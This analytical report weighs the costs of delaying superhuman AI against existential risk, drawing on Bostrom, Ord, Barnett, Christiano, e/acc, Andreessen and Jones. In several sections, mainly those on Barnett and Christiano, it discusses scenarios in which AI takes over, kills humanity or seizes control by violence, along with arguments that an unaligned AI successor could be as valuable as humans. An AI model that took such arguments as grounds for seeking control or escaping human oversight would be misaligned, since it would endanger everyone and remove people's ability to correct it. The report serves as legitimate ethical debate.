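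Suppose humanity produces one unit of value a year until it can settle space, and 1,000 units a year after that. The technology to do so would arrive in year 10, but people could delay it until year 11. In one scenario, a physical event ends civilization in year 1,010. In the other, the technology destroys its makers 1,000 years after it arrives.

| What ends civilization | Total value, technology in year 10 | Total value, technology in year 11 | Effect of the delay |
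|---|---|---|---|
| A physical event in year 1,010 | 1,000,010 | 999,011 | −999 |
| The technology, 1,000 years after it arrives | 1,000,010 | 1,000,011 | +1 |

In the first timeline, the delay loses 999 units, the difference between a year with the technology and a year without it. In the second, the delay adds one ordinary year before the same thousand good years.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives examples of endings whose timing doesn't depend on progress and endings whose timing does. The death of the Sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would come at the same time however fast progress went. Nuclear war, the early exhaustion of resources or a slow slide into bureaucracy and decadence might come sooner if progress did. The essay treats both kinds as very plausible and does not say which is likelier. Galaxies move out of reach on a fixed schedule, so delay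 loses some of them in either case. But people who want to hurry because there are trillions of good years ahead are assuming that starting later would not delay the end by the same amount.

If people face some danger every year until the technology arrives, getting it a year earlier spares them a year of that danger, which favours speed. Ord points out that this could make faster progress worthwhile even if it also brought forward the end of civilization. The size of the effect depends on how high the yearly danger is.

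*How useful is "Progress"?* (Christiano, 2013) is more skeptical of haste in general, arguing that faster progress gets people to their destination sooner but doesn't change the destination. Ord would agree that this makes speed less important than safety, but his formula shows that speed can still matter. If the end date is fixed and the destination is a civilization billions of times more valuable than ours, arriving a year earlier is worth an enormous amount.

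Even then, a year's head start is worth the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, while a better chance of survival is worth more the longer the future lasts. In Ord's example, raising the chance of surviving present dangers from 80% to 81% makes the expected future 1.25% more valuable. If humanity quickly reaches a high level of value and stays there for a million years, that gain would justify a delay of about 12,500 years. Ord also considers a future in which value keeps growing as the cube of time, in line with the volume of space that people settle. The last year would then be worth four times as much as the average one, and the same gain would justify a delay of only about 3,000 years.

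### Whether more galaxies keep adding value

This section has so far valued every galaxy equally, but few people's own desires work that way. A contributor to *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that selfish desires would be satisfied almost at once because the universe contains so much, and that nearly everything else would go towards the welfare of other minds. Someone who cares only about their own prospects and those of people they know therefore has little reason to mind losing three galaxies a year.

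Someone could think the same of value in general. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of settled galaxies adds the same amount of value. The first 140,000 galaxies would then provide half the value of all 20 billion, and losing 1% of the galaxies would reduce the total by only about 0.04%. Or suppose value stops growing once civilization has filled a few dozen galaxies. The Local Group would then be enough, and since its galaxies never drift away from us, cosmic expansion would cause no loss of value however long people waited.

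Views like these weaken both the cosmic argument for haste and the argument for sacrificing people now alive to protect the far future. If a few dozen galaxies hold all the value there could be, the future is worth far less than Bostrom's total, and deaths during a delay matter more by comparison.

This conclusion is harder to reach on the total view, where the billionth galaxy full of happy people matters as much as the first. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes one attempt. Other universes might contain vastly more resources than ours, and someone who did not yet know which universe they would live in might agree to give up influence in a small one for influence in a large one. If that would have been a good deal, the argument goes, a total utilitarian in our universe should act as if they had made it and stop worrying about waste here. The essay concedes that they may not accept this.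 They could reasonably say that nobody made the deal, and that the people they could help are in this universe.

### What a year, a century and ten thousand years would cost

The table assumes that every galaxy counts equally, that the end date is fixed, and that a year's delay in superhuman AI delays settlement by a full year. The last column is for an example in which we meet neighbours who expand as fast as we do after a billion years, and whatever they settle is counted as lost.

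| Delay | Galaxies out of reach | Share lost to expansion (Ord) | Upper limit on natural losses (Christiano) | Share lost to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 3 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| 100 years | about 300 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 10,000 years | about 30,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |

By Ord's figures, waiting 10,000 years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of failure by 0.0002 percentage points. If neighbouring civilisations were expanding towards us, the reduction would need to be about 0.002 points. Neither figure includes background risk, which would shorten the acceptable wait, as it also shortens Bostrom's 10 million years.

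## Barnett's objection that AI successors would carry civilization on

Bostrom and Ord both weigh a small loss from waiting against the loss of the whole future. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause a loss on that scale, because nobody would be left to settle any galaxy. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in a February 2025 post that an AI takeover is different because the machines would survive and might build a civilization as large as any that people could have built.

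### The missing premise

Barnett was writing for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom want AI developers to slow down. Their usual case, as he reconstructs it, starts from Bostrom's argument that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth a long delay. It adds that AI is such a risk and that a delay would give researchers time to reduce it. They conclude that developers should wait, even if people now alive go without cures in the meantime.

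Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument concerns catastrophes after which nothing good can happen. If the only restaurant in a village burns down, the villagers have nowhere to eat out. If a stranger instead drives out the owners and runs the restaurant himself, he does them a terrible wrong, but whether the villagers eat worse depends on how he cooks. Barnett thinks an AI takeover resembles the second case, even if it kills every human. Applying Bostrom's conclusion to a takeover therefore requires the further premise that the successor's civilization would be worth less than ours.

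Barnett accepts that someone could defend this premise by arguing that the machines would not be conscious, that a takeover would bring immense suffering, or that humans are likelier than AI to promote everyone's welfare. But he says he has seen few serious attempts to do so. Many effective altruists hold that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, which would allow machines to be conscious. Without the premise, he thinks, the case for delay rests on attachment to the human species, which the total view gives no weight.

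Barnett's complaint that people rarely defend the premise is only partly fair. A commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of superhuman AI, expects an AI takeover to fill the universe with tiny meaningless structures and little or no consciousness. Some people had therefore defended the premise, although one person's forecast about minds nobody has built is not strong evidence. The premise could also be true even if people rarely defend it. Barnett says he is making only a narrow claim about how people argue. He finds it plausible that AI would create as much value as humans, but his post does not try to prove it.

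### Why an unintended successor might be worth as much

Barnett makes that case at length in an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He calls an AI unaligned if it doesn't share human preferences. He thinks even a machine that wanted only paperclips might matter morally, since it might enjoy making them. People get satisfaction from luxury wristwatches, and he doesn't see why wanting a watch is much worthier than wanting a paperclip.

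Barnett also doubts that anyone will build such a machine by accident. Developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, so he expects unaligned systems to have aims that resemble ours without matching them. He concedes that a system could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. This seriously weakens his argument, since a system could learn what kindness is from human writing and still not value it.

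Barnett uses octopuses to argue that consciousness is probably not a rare accident. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so evolution may have produced consciousness at least twice. But octopuses and humans are both animals with nervous systems and bodies to keep alive, so they are weaker evidence about computers. Barnett adds that most theories of consciousness describe it as a kind of information processing, which machines could share with animals, though nobody knows which of these theories, if any, is right.

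A reader of the essay attributed the opposite expectation to a view of intelligence as pure skill at reaching goals. On this view, joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans happen to care about, and a machine could outdo us without any of them. The octopus example will not persuade someone who believes this, because consciousness might have evolved in both humans and octopuses without being part of what makes a mind effective.

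Barnett also thinks that a future under human control would not be as good as its defenders imagine. Few people are total utilitarians. Most would rather keep a forest wild than build a datacentre there for a million happy digital minds, and when people breed other conscious beings, it is usually for food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend their wealth mainly on themselves and their families. Whether their machines were conscious would then depend mostly on whether conscious workers were cheaper to run than unconscious ones, which would probably be the same whether humans or AIs were in charge.

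Christiano had already given a reason to doubt this in a 2018 discussion. If an AI fills the universe with some object for its own reasons, and the object happens to have good experiences, he thinks the total will probably be negligible because nobody is trying to produce them. Suppose a galaxy used deliberately for welfare produces a thousand times as much welfare as one used for something else. People who devoted 1% of their galaxies to welfare would then do about ten times as much good as a successor that devoted none. But nobody knows the true multiple, and the same reasoning would favour the successor if caring about welfare were more common among the machines than among people. Barnett thinks some machines would care about welfare if they were conscious themselves.

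### Whether a takeover is like a new generation

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the way every generation ages, dies and leaves the world to people who did not exist when it was young. He distinguishes the people alive today from humanity across all time. When today's people have died, their mixture of values will be gone, and nobody calls that an existential catastrophe. He does not think it would be fine for everyone to die, but he is not sure that being replaced by AI would be much worse than being replaced by our descendants.

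One commenter answered that children share our genes and grow up in our culture, so most of what we value survives in them. Barnett replied that the AI systems people build will also inherit a good deal from us through their training. The two sides disagree about which inheritance preserves more of what we value. We have a great deal of evidence that children in almost every known society grow up to love their friends and grieve for their dead, but no comparable evidence about superhuman AI.

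The way an AI gains power may also be evidence of how good a successor it would be. Another commenter expected that an AI which seized control by violence would be among the less worthy successors, and that people who took their time could design a much better one. This seems right, though such an AI might still manage civilization well. Its violence would be a reason to worry about how it would treat those in its power.

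### Whether people may simply prefer humanity

Several commenters accepted Barnett's charge and saw nothing wrong with it. One said he valued the continuation of human civilization over an AI civilization that had killed everyone, and that this strongly influenced his choices. Others argued that people can judge what matters only by their own values, and that an AI that did not share those values would probably fill the universe with things we have no reason to care about, much as a stranger who furnished your house at random would be unlikely to choose what you like.

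Barnett asked whose values "human values" refers to, since one person's values differ from another's and from those of future generations. He suggested replacing the phrase with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. The substitution supports his point less than he hopes, because North Americans and Kenyans disagree about plenty of things but agree that pain is bad and friendship is good. A world run by either would therefore contain much that the other cared about. Whether the same is true of a world run by an AI is in dispute.

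The commenters also asked why Barnett's own boundary, which includes beings with welfare or preferences but excludes plants and rocks, was less arbitrary than theirs. Barnett agreed that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a neutral enough standpoint. He only wanted people who favour humanity to stop presenting this as a utilitarian conclusion. His objection has no force against someone who openly prefers humanity, but such a person cannot use Bostrom's vast estimates of future lives without explaining why only human lives count.

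A different defence combines the person-affecting view with what people now alive want. A couple who could have a baby or buy a robot owe nothing to either before it exists, but they want the baby, and that is reason enough to have one. In the same way, most people want humanity to continue, and AI systems that do not exist yet have no wishes to weigh against theirs. A reader objected that if some civilization is going to exist either way, even someone who thinks nothing is lost when a life never starts should ask which civilization would contain more misery.

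Barnett thinks the wish for humanity to continue is real but fairly weak. As evidence, he points out that people save little for distant descendants. A commenter replied that people save little for the far future because no individual's savings will determine whether humanity survives. Barnett also imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. He suspects most people would choose the first. They probably would, but this shows only that the preference has limits. Similarly, a woman who would not endure torture to keep her grandmother's house may still refuse a very good price for it.

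### Christiano's more conditional answer

In a 2018 post on the same question, Christiano asks which unaligned AIs people should be content to hand the future to. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the future under a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as the future under an aligned AI.

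He thinks that people who trust whatever AI comes next picture it as children, when they could just as accurately picture corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the galaxies maximizing something like profit, and it is not obvious that this would have any value. He also warns against treating sympathy for AI as a reason to give it power. A lost child deserves a meal and a bed, but that is no reason to give him the car keys. The mistake is dangerous because companies may soon build systems that seem more human than people do, and anyone who doubted them would look heartless.

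But Christiano rejects the view that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. Suppose people simulated the evolution of life on a computer until a civilization appeared, then gave it control of the real world. If every civilization in the universe did this, they would in effect swap homes, and all would avoid a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilizations from collecting extra homes, each would hand over control only to a simulated civilization that would have done the same in its place. Christiano admits that the plan is insane and hopelessly impractical. He uses it to argue that at least one unaligned successor would be good, so there are probably many, and it is worth finding out which ones are.

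Some readers replied that the simulated civilization would be a good successor only because its values resembled ours, and that this makes it aligned in the sense that matters. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, so this part of the dispute is largely about the definition. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay on his post, considers whether an unaligned AI might be valuable by its own values and even by ours. Only its value by our values can be a factor in a human decision about when to launch.

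Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He thought further reflection might change his estimate to zero or to above 90%. He still strongly preferred to build an aligned AI, because people could hand over control later, after more thought, but probably couldn't get it back once they gave it up.

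### How much the successor's value matters

The dispute can be put into a formula, which is this report's own. Count the good outcome as 1 and the future under an unintended successor as *v*, the relative value of the successor. Let *p* be the chance that a launch now produces an unintended successor, whether or not its future would be worthless. (Extinction with nothing left behind is the case where *v* is 0.) On average, a launch now is worth 1 − *p*(1 − *v*). Waiting a year lowers *p* but loses a share *k* of whatever is at stake, so waiting pays if:

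(yearly fall in *p*) × (1 − *v*) > *k* × [1 − *p*(1 − *v*)]

The left side is the benefit of a year's safety work, which is the drop in the chance of getting the wrong successor multiplied by how much worse that successor would be. The right side is the loss from starting a year late.

Suppose a year's wait cuts *p* by one percentage point. If *k* is one in a billion, as it is under Bostrom's assumptions, waiting is better unless *v* is within about one ten-millionth of 1. People should then wait a year even if the successor they would avoid is 99.99% as good as the intended one. If *k* is 0.1%, which is about the yearly loss from a background risk of 10% per century, waiting is better only when *v* is below about 0.9. The table shows how much a year's wait must lower *p* to offset the loss from delay, if *p* starts at 20%.

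| Relative value of the successor (*v*) | *k* = 1 in a billion | *k* = 0.1% | *k* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 in a billion | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.25 (Christiano's guess) | 1.1 in a billion | 0.11 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 in a billion | 0.18 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.9 | 10 in a billion | 1 point | 10 points |
| 0.99 | 100 in a billion | 10 points | impossible |

If delay loses only starlight and receding galaxies, it makes almost no difference to the case for waiting whether an unintended successor would be worth nothing or half as much as the intended one. The difference starts to matter when each year of delay loses a noticeable share of the future, and at 1% a year it can determine whether delay is worthwhile.

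In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is an estimate of the product *p*(1 − *v*). Together with his earlier guess that *v* is about 0.25, it implies a *p* of roughly 13% to 27%, though he gave the two figures three years apart and may have changed his mind about either. If research could halve *p*, these estimates would justify waiting about 50 to 120 years at a *k* of 0.1%.

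### What follows if nobody knows

Nobody knows *v*, but someone who maximizes expected value needs only its average. Suppose there is an even chance that the successor would be unconscious and its future worthless, and an even chance that its future would be worth 0.8. The formula then gives the same result as if *v* were certainly 0.4. Now suppose the better possibility is worth 2, because machines can turn energy into happiness more efficiently than people would. The average rises to 1, and a 50% chance of a worthless future no longer gives any reason to wait. A cautious person might prefer a certain value to a gamble with the same average, just as people pay more than their average loss to insure their houses. But Barnett's objection is addressed to total utilitarians, who usually go by the average.

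The average may also be lower than it seems, because *v* can be negative. One reader of Christiano's post noted that a successor indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of worker minds that felt pain, if pain made them work better. Another noted that a worthless successor might crowd out worthwhile aliens.

When commenters urged delay as the prudent default, Barnett answered that AI civilization might turn out far better or far worse than ours, and that without evidence people should suspend judgment. He would then decide by the effects on people now alive, which he thinks favour speed. If ignorance means that the average *v* is 1, the left side of the formula is zero, and any loss from delay is a reason to launch. If the average is above 1, research that makes the intended outcome more likely makes the future worse, so delaying for that research loses value through both the delay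 and the worse future.

But ignorance about which future would be better does not imply that the successor's is worth as much as ours on average. Suppose the successor's future is equally likely to be twice as good as ours or half as good. If we set the value of ours at 100, the successor's is worth 200 or 50, an average of 125, which favors hurrying. If we instead set the successor's at 100, ours is worth 50 or 200, also an average of 125, which favors waiting. Since the same assumption supports both conclusions, choosing between them requires evidence about what AI would want and whether it would feel anything.

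When *k* is tiny, the decision depends entirely on that evidence. An average *v* of 0.999 would justify a long wait, while 1.001 would justify no wait at all. Barnett warns that people who act on a 51% to 49% judgment will keep reversing course, which is a fair point about policy. But a strict total utilitarian can't join him in deciding by the interests of people now alive, because a thousandth of the future's total value outweighs anything that happens to them.

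Waiting might also reveal what *v* is. One commenter said that people should postpone their replacement until they have studied what AI systems want. Suppose a launch now would certainly produce an unintended successor, equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, so that launching is worth 1 on average. If ten years of research showed which value was correct, people could launch the successor if it was worth 2 and otherwise hold out for the intended outcome, worth 1, for an average of 1.5. At a *k* of 0.1%, the ten years would lose only about 1% of this. Not knowing *v* is then a reason to wait, even though its average is 1.

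In reply to a similar point about keeping options open, Barnett says that the options are worth something only to someone who trusts humanity to choose well. He expects people to use the time to make AI serve human interests, which could entrench poor values. He also denies that waiting is neutral, because descendants will replace the present generation if AI does not. On the total view, both sides need more than the fact that nobody knows *v*. Defenders of a long delay need to show that the average *v* is below 1 by a margin that grows with *k*, or that people would learn what *v* is and act on it. Barnett needs to show that the average is close to 1 or above it, and his points about human writing and octopuses are a start.

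## The accelerationist charge that slowing AI costs lives

Barnett holds that people who cannot tell whose civilization would be better should decide by the interests of those now alive, which he thinks favour speed. Effective accelerationists also want speed, but they argue for it from the laws of physics. Their movement, e/acc, formed on Twitter, and its name is a play on effective altruism. One of its founding texts is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published under pseudonyms in July of that year. Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) added a moral accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that people who slow AI are responsible for deaths it would have prevented.

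### The argument from thermodynamics

The *Notes* begin with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight flows through a pond, the matter can rearrange itself so that it takes in more useful energy and gives it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favours futures in which matter gets better at this. Living things are good at it and copy themselves, so life spreads, and intelligence helps them find energy faster. They describe states and companies as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the organisms most useful to civilization.

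They conclude that people should speed this process up rather than try to steer it from above. They expect central control to fail because a regulator sees only part of an economy and has to rely on crude models of it. They also argue that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing variety, borrowing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster the more its members vary in fitness.

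They say they aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilizations that use ever more energy. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether brains or machines carry intelligence on. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and holds that consciousness will have to move out of living bodies to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord compare loyalty to the human form to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they point out that we would not exist if every species before us had feared its own offshoots. They do not discuss what would happen to the humans left behind.

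### Whether a physical tendency is a reason to promote it

The physics that accelerationists cite supports a narrower claim than the one they draw from it. Gavin Crooks and other physicists showed that a process which releases an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is e^(*Q*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*) times as likely as the same process running backwards, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. A burning log releases a lot of heat, so nobody sees smoke and ash turn back into a log. But the theorem doesn't determine whether or when a log will burn, and the log may lie in a shed for fifty years before anyone lights it. England's proposal goes further, but the outcome still depends partly on how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. The movement needs a much stronger principle, which *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes as favouring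 the spread of ever more complex, intelligent and productive life.

If the stronger principle were true, it would be a forecast, and it would give no more reason to help than Sutton's claim that AI is inevitable. One reader replied to the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. He spends the appointment describing how nitrogen moves through the soil. His description may be correct, but it gives no reason to let her die.

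A defender could answer that the process worth promoting is the growth of life, so curing the patient serves it. This is a better view, but it no longer rests on thermodynamics. A forest fire turns useful energy into heat far faster than a growing forest does, and we prefer the forest because of what lives there. Over the last few centuries people have become healthier and freer while using more energy, so it is easy to slide from valuing health and freedom to valuing energy use itself, which can increase without making anyone healthier or freer.

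### Whether competition would weed out worthless successors

Jezos and bayeslord judge a civilization largely by how much energy it captures and uses, and a worthless galaxy of unconscious factories could do very well by that standard. They don't expect such a galaxy, because they think consciousness arises naturally once a mind is large and complex enough, and that conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombie" ones, which think without feeling anything.

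They give almost no evidence for either claim. Chess programs beat every human player and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing. If feelings take energy to produce and do nothing for performance, competition would favour systems without them. And if a single successor gained control early, it would have no conscious rivals to lose to, however inefficient it was.

Even if the zombies lost, a conscious civilization that spent everything on expansion would tend to overrun one that made time for music and friendship, just as a shop that never closes takes customers from one that shuts on Sundays. Competition might also favour the suffering workers that Christiano's reader feared, so the winners might feel a great deal and still have lives that nobody would want.

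*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a contributor's objection that it is a smear to claim Verdon would be content with an AI that killed everyone. On this account, Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and his supporters trust markets to keep AI aligned. If so, he measures value by consciousness rather than energy, and the dispute is about whether markets would protect consciousness. Markets give people what they will pay for as long as people have the money, but after a handover to AI, machines might do most of the spending.

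The point about variety is more persuasive. Restaurants improve because bad ones close and other cooks learn from them, and no ministry of food could do as well. But if a failed AI launch ended civilization, nobody would be left to learn from it. Jezos and bayeslord also warn against keeping humanity in a static equilibrium, which is a fair objection to never building superhuman AI, but not to doing ten more years of safety research first.

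### Andreessen's charge of murder

Andreessen lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but he does not share their indifference about who inherits the future. In his manifesto, machines work for people, people remain the masters of technology, and the human population grows to 50 billion or more and settles other planets. He appears to hold the same view today. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode about the text. In May, while discussing public fear of AI in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he described AI as a way of augmenting human thought. In June, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he again argued that AI would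 expand what people can do and would not replace them. So his charge against delay does not depend on e/acc's physics or on any wish for succession.

Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he expects people and machines working together to find new cures. He infers that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls the deaths that an AI would have averted, had it not been prevented from existing, "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, applies this to regulation, but Andreessen's wording is broad enough to cover a company that pauses by choice. He also writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with an accusation of murder.

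Many proposals to slow AI are narrower than the ones Andreessen attacks. For instance, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Such a law need not restrict automatic braking software in cars, so it may not cause many of the deaths Andreessen has in mind.

### Killing, letting die, and research nobody has done

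Murder is deliberate killing. People who want to slow AI do not intend anyone's death, and the patients die of cancer or heart disease. Most people also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A man who pushes a stranger into a river does something worse than a man who walks past a drowning stranger, though the second man may also behave very badly.

Some philosophers deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in to drown him, sees him slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems as wicked as the first, but that may be because both wanted the boy dead, whereas people who call for slower AI do not want anyone to die of cancer.

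Dropping the distinction altogether would also make nearly everyone a killer. A cancer researcher who retired at 60 instead of 65 would count as one, and so would a donor who bought a boat instead of malaria nets. Andreessen's own firm would be guilty of killing whenever it backed a games studio instead of a drug developer.

Patients also seem to have no claim to research that nobody has done. If a pharmacist has a man's medicine on the shelf and refuses to hand it over, he can complain because he is entitled to it. He has no such complaint against a chemist who might have invented a medicine but became a teacher, because he has no right to her labour. A company that pauses its own research is in much the same position as the chemist, unless it has promised the work to somebody or taken public money to do it.

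### When a government forbids a cure

Accelerationists are right that a government does more than fail to help when it outlaws the research behind a cure, because it stops people who are willing to do the work. If a gunman prevents a surgeon from operating, the patient dies of his illness, but his family will rightly blame the gunman. Likewise, someone with no right to a chemist's labour can still object when a third party forbids the chemist to offer it.

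Yet it can be right to stop a rescue. Suppose a rockfall traps twenty miners, and their friends want to blast a way in. Engineers think the blast has a one in ten chance of bursting a dam and drowning a town of a thousand people. A sheriff who forbids the blast may be condemning the miners, but he does not murder them. He does owe it to them to have good evidence that the dam is in danger, to lift the ban as soon as the danger passes, and to help look for another way in. If the chance of a flood were one in a million, his ban would be indefensible.

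Drug regulators regularly face the sheriff's choice. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her caution made her famous, but people who die while a good drug awaits approval are much harder to identify, because nobody knows which of them it would have saved. Some economists complain that regulators therefore worry too much about approving a bad drug and too little about delaying a good one. People deciding whether to delay AI could easily make the same mistake, since a catastrophe is easier to picture than some extra hospital deaths each year.

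Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 people a year if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 300,000 before doctors noticed. A two-year trial that would reveal the defect loses 18,000 lives on average, since the drug is safe nine times out of ten, and avoids 30,000 expected deaths, so the regulator should run it. A five-year trial that revealed nothing more would lose 45,000 lives on average to avoid the same 30,000 deaths, so the regulator should refuse it. Neither trial is murder, but the longer one is a serious mistake, and the regulator has to count the people who die waiting to know which trial is worth running.

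Superhuman AI calls for more caution than a drug in one respect. Regulators can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers and withdraw it if it does harm, but nobody knows how to hand control to an AI on a small scale or take it back afterwards. However, a drug trial usually has an end date and criteria for success. People who want to delay AI often have neither, so a justified wait could easily become an unjustified one, like the five-year trial.

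### Risks that other people have not accepted

Some patients want drugs before regulators approve them. In 2007 a US appeals court ruled that dying patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that the government has not approved. In 2018 Congress passed a law that lets people with life-threatening illnesses ask manufacturers for drugs that have passed only the first stage of testing. Supporters of such laws argue that these patients are dying anyway and should be free to take the risk.

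This reasoning does not carry over to superhuman AI. A woman who tries an untested drug risks only her own life, which she is entitled to do. A company that launches an AI with a 10% failure risk also endangers her neighbours, their healthy children and people in countries that had no say, and she cannot accept that risk for them.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, made a similar complaint when he left the industry in September 2026. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is one man's account of his colleagues' beliefs, but if it is right, the developers are taking the risk knowingly, and Andreessen's accusation could be turned on them. If causing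 deaths that one foresees but does not intend is a form of murder, then so is launching an AI that kills eight billion people after its makers had put the chance of that at 10%.

Consent cannot be an absolute requirement, since every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. We accept this because the risk to each pedestrian is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers who injure people must compensate them. A 10% chance of extinction is not small, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

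The people who would die during a delay have not consented either. An eighty-year-old with heart failure never agreed to wait for a cure so that others would be safer. Defenders of delay can reply that her illness would threaten her even if nobody had thought of AI, while developers create the danger of a launch. That difference matters, but less so when a ban keeps the cure from her. Her complaint also grows stronger as the risk of failure falls, and if that risk were one in a million, she would have the better case.

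Delay can therefore lead to deaths without being murder, and people who favour it have to count those deaths. Amodei accepts this loss and still favours a slower pace. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* quotes his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and AFP quotes his admission that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits". The count should include only the deaths that the delay adds. If a five-year pause moves a cure from 2040 to 2045, it adds the deaths the cure would have prevented in those five years. If doctors using existing AI would find the cure in 2042 despite the pause, it adds only two years of deaths.

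## Jones's model of faster growth against the risk of extinction

People who wait for AI lose income as well as lives. If AI would make everyone richer, each year of delay leaves them with smaller homes and worse schools than they could have had. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, weighed this loss against the chance that AI kills everyone in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later revised and published in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He found that the risk of extinction worth taking can be as high as one in three or as low as one in fifty, depending on how much extra money matters to people who already have plenty.

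### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner who can switch on an advanced AI and run it for *T* years. While it runs, consumption per person (what each person spends on goods and services) grows at a rate *g*, which he sets at 10% a year, about five times the US rate over the past 150 years. Each year it runs also carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. He tries 1% and 2%, and admits that he made both numbers up. The planner then switches the AI off, and if humanity has survived, consumption per person stays at the level it has reached.

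If consumption today is *c*₀, it ends up at *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives to enjoy it with probability e^(−*δT*). The planner picks the *T* that maximizes:

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Here *u* is the welfare a person gets from a year at that level of consumption, and death counts as zero. The planner should stop when consumption reaches the level *c* at which:

*L*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

A year of life is worth *L*(*c*) years of consumption to someone who consumes *c*. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so *L* is about 6 today. If *δ* is 1%, running the AI for another year loses 1% of a year of life on average, which is worth 6% of a year's consumption. It also raises consumption by 10%, so the planner should keep running it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and once *L*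 reaches 10 the loss equals the gain. If *δ* is 2%, the loss is 12% from the start, more than the gain, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

The length of the future and the number of people both cancel out of this equation. A long future makes caution more valuable in Bostrom's argument, but Jones's planner has no option to wait. Refusing the AI leaves people poorer in every future year, so a longer future raises the loss from refusing as much as it raises the loss from extinction.

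### What a doubled income is worth

How long the AI should run depends on how quickly *L* rises, which depends on diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each extra dollar to add less welfare than the one before. A curvature parameter, *γ*, measures the strength of this tendency. Suppose one woman consumes $20,000 a year and another $200,000, and both double their consumption. If *γ* is 1, both gain the same amount, about 0.7 points on a scale where an average American year is worth 6. If *γ* is 2, the poorer woman's year goes from 5 points to 6 and the richer woman's from 6.8 to 6.9, because no amount of money can then lift a year above 7.

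If each woman could have her raise permanently by accepting a single risk of immediate death, then with *γ* at 2 the poorer woman should accept a risk of up to about 17%, and the richer woman up to about 1.4%. With *γ* at 1, their limits are about 12% and 8%. Jones reaches the same conclusion about countries, since an extra thousand dollars means more to poor people than to rich ones. He also worries, in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

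The table gives his results for a planner who starts at the American average.

| Curvature (*γ*) | Best running time if *δ* = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Best running time if *δ* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | never start |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | never start |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | never start |

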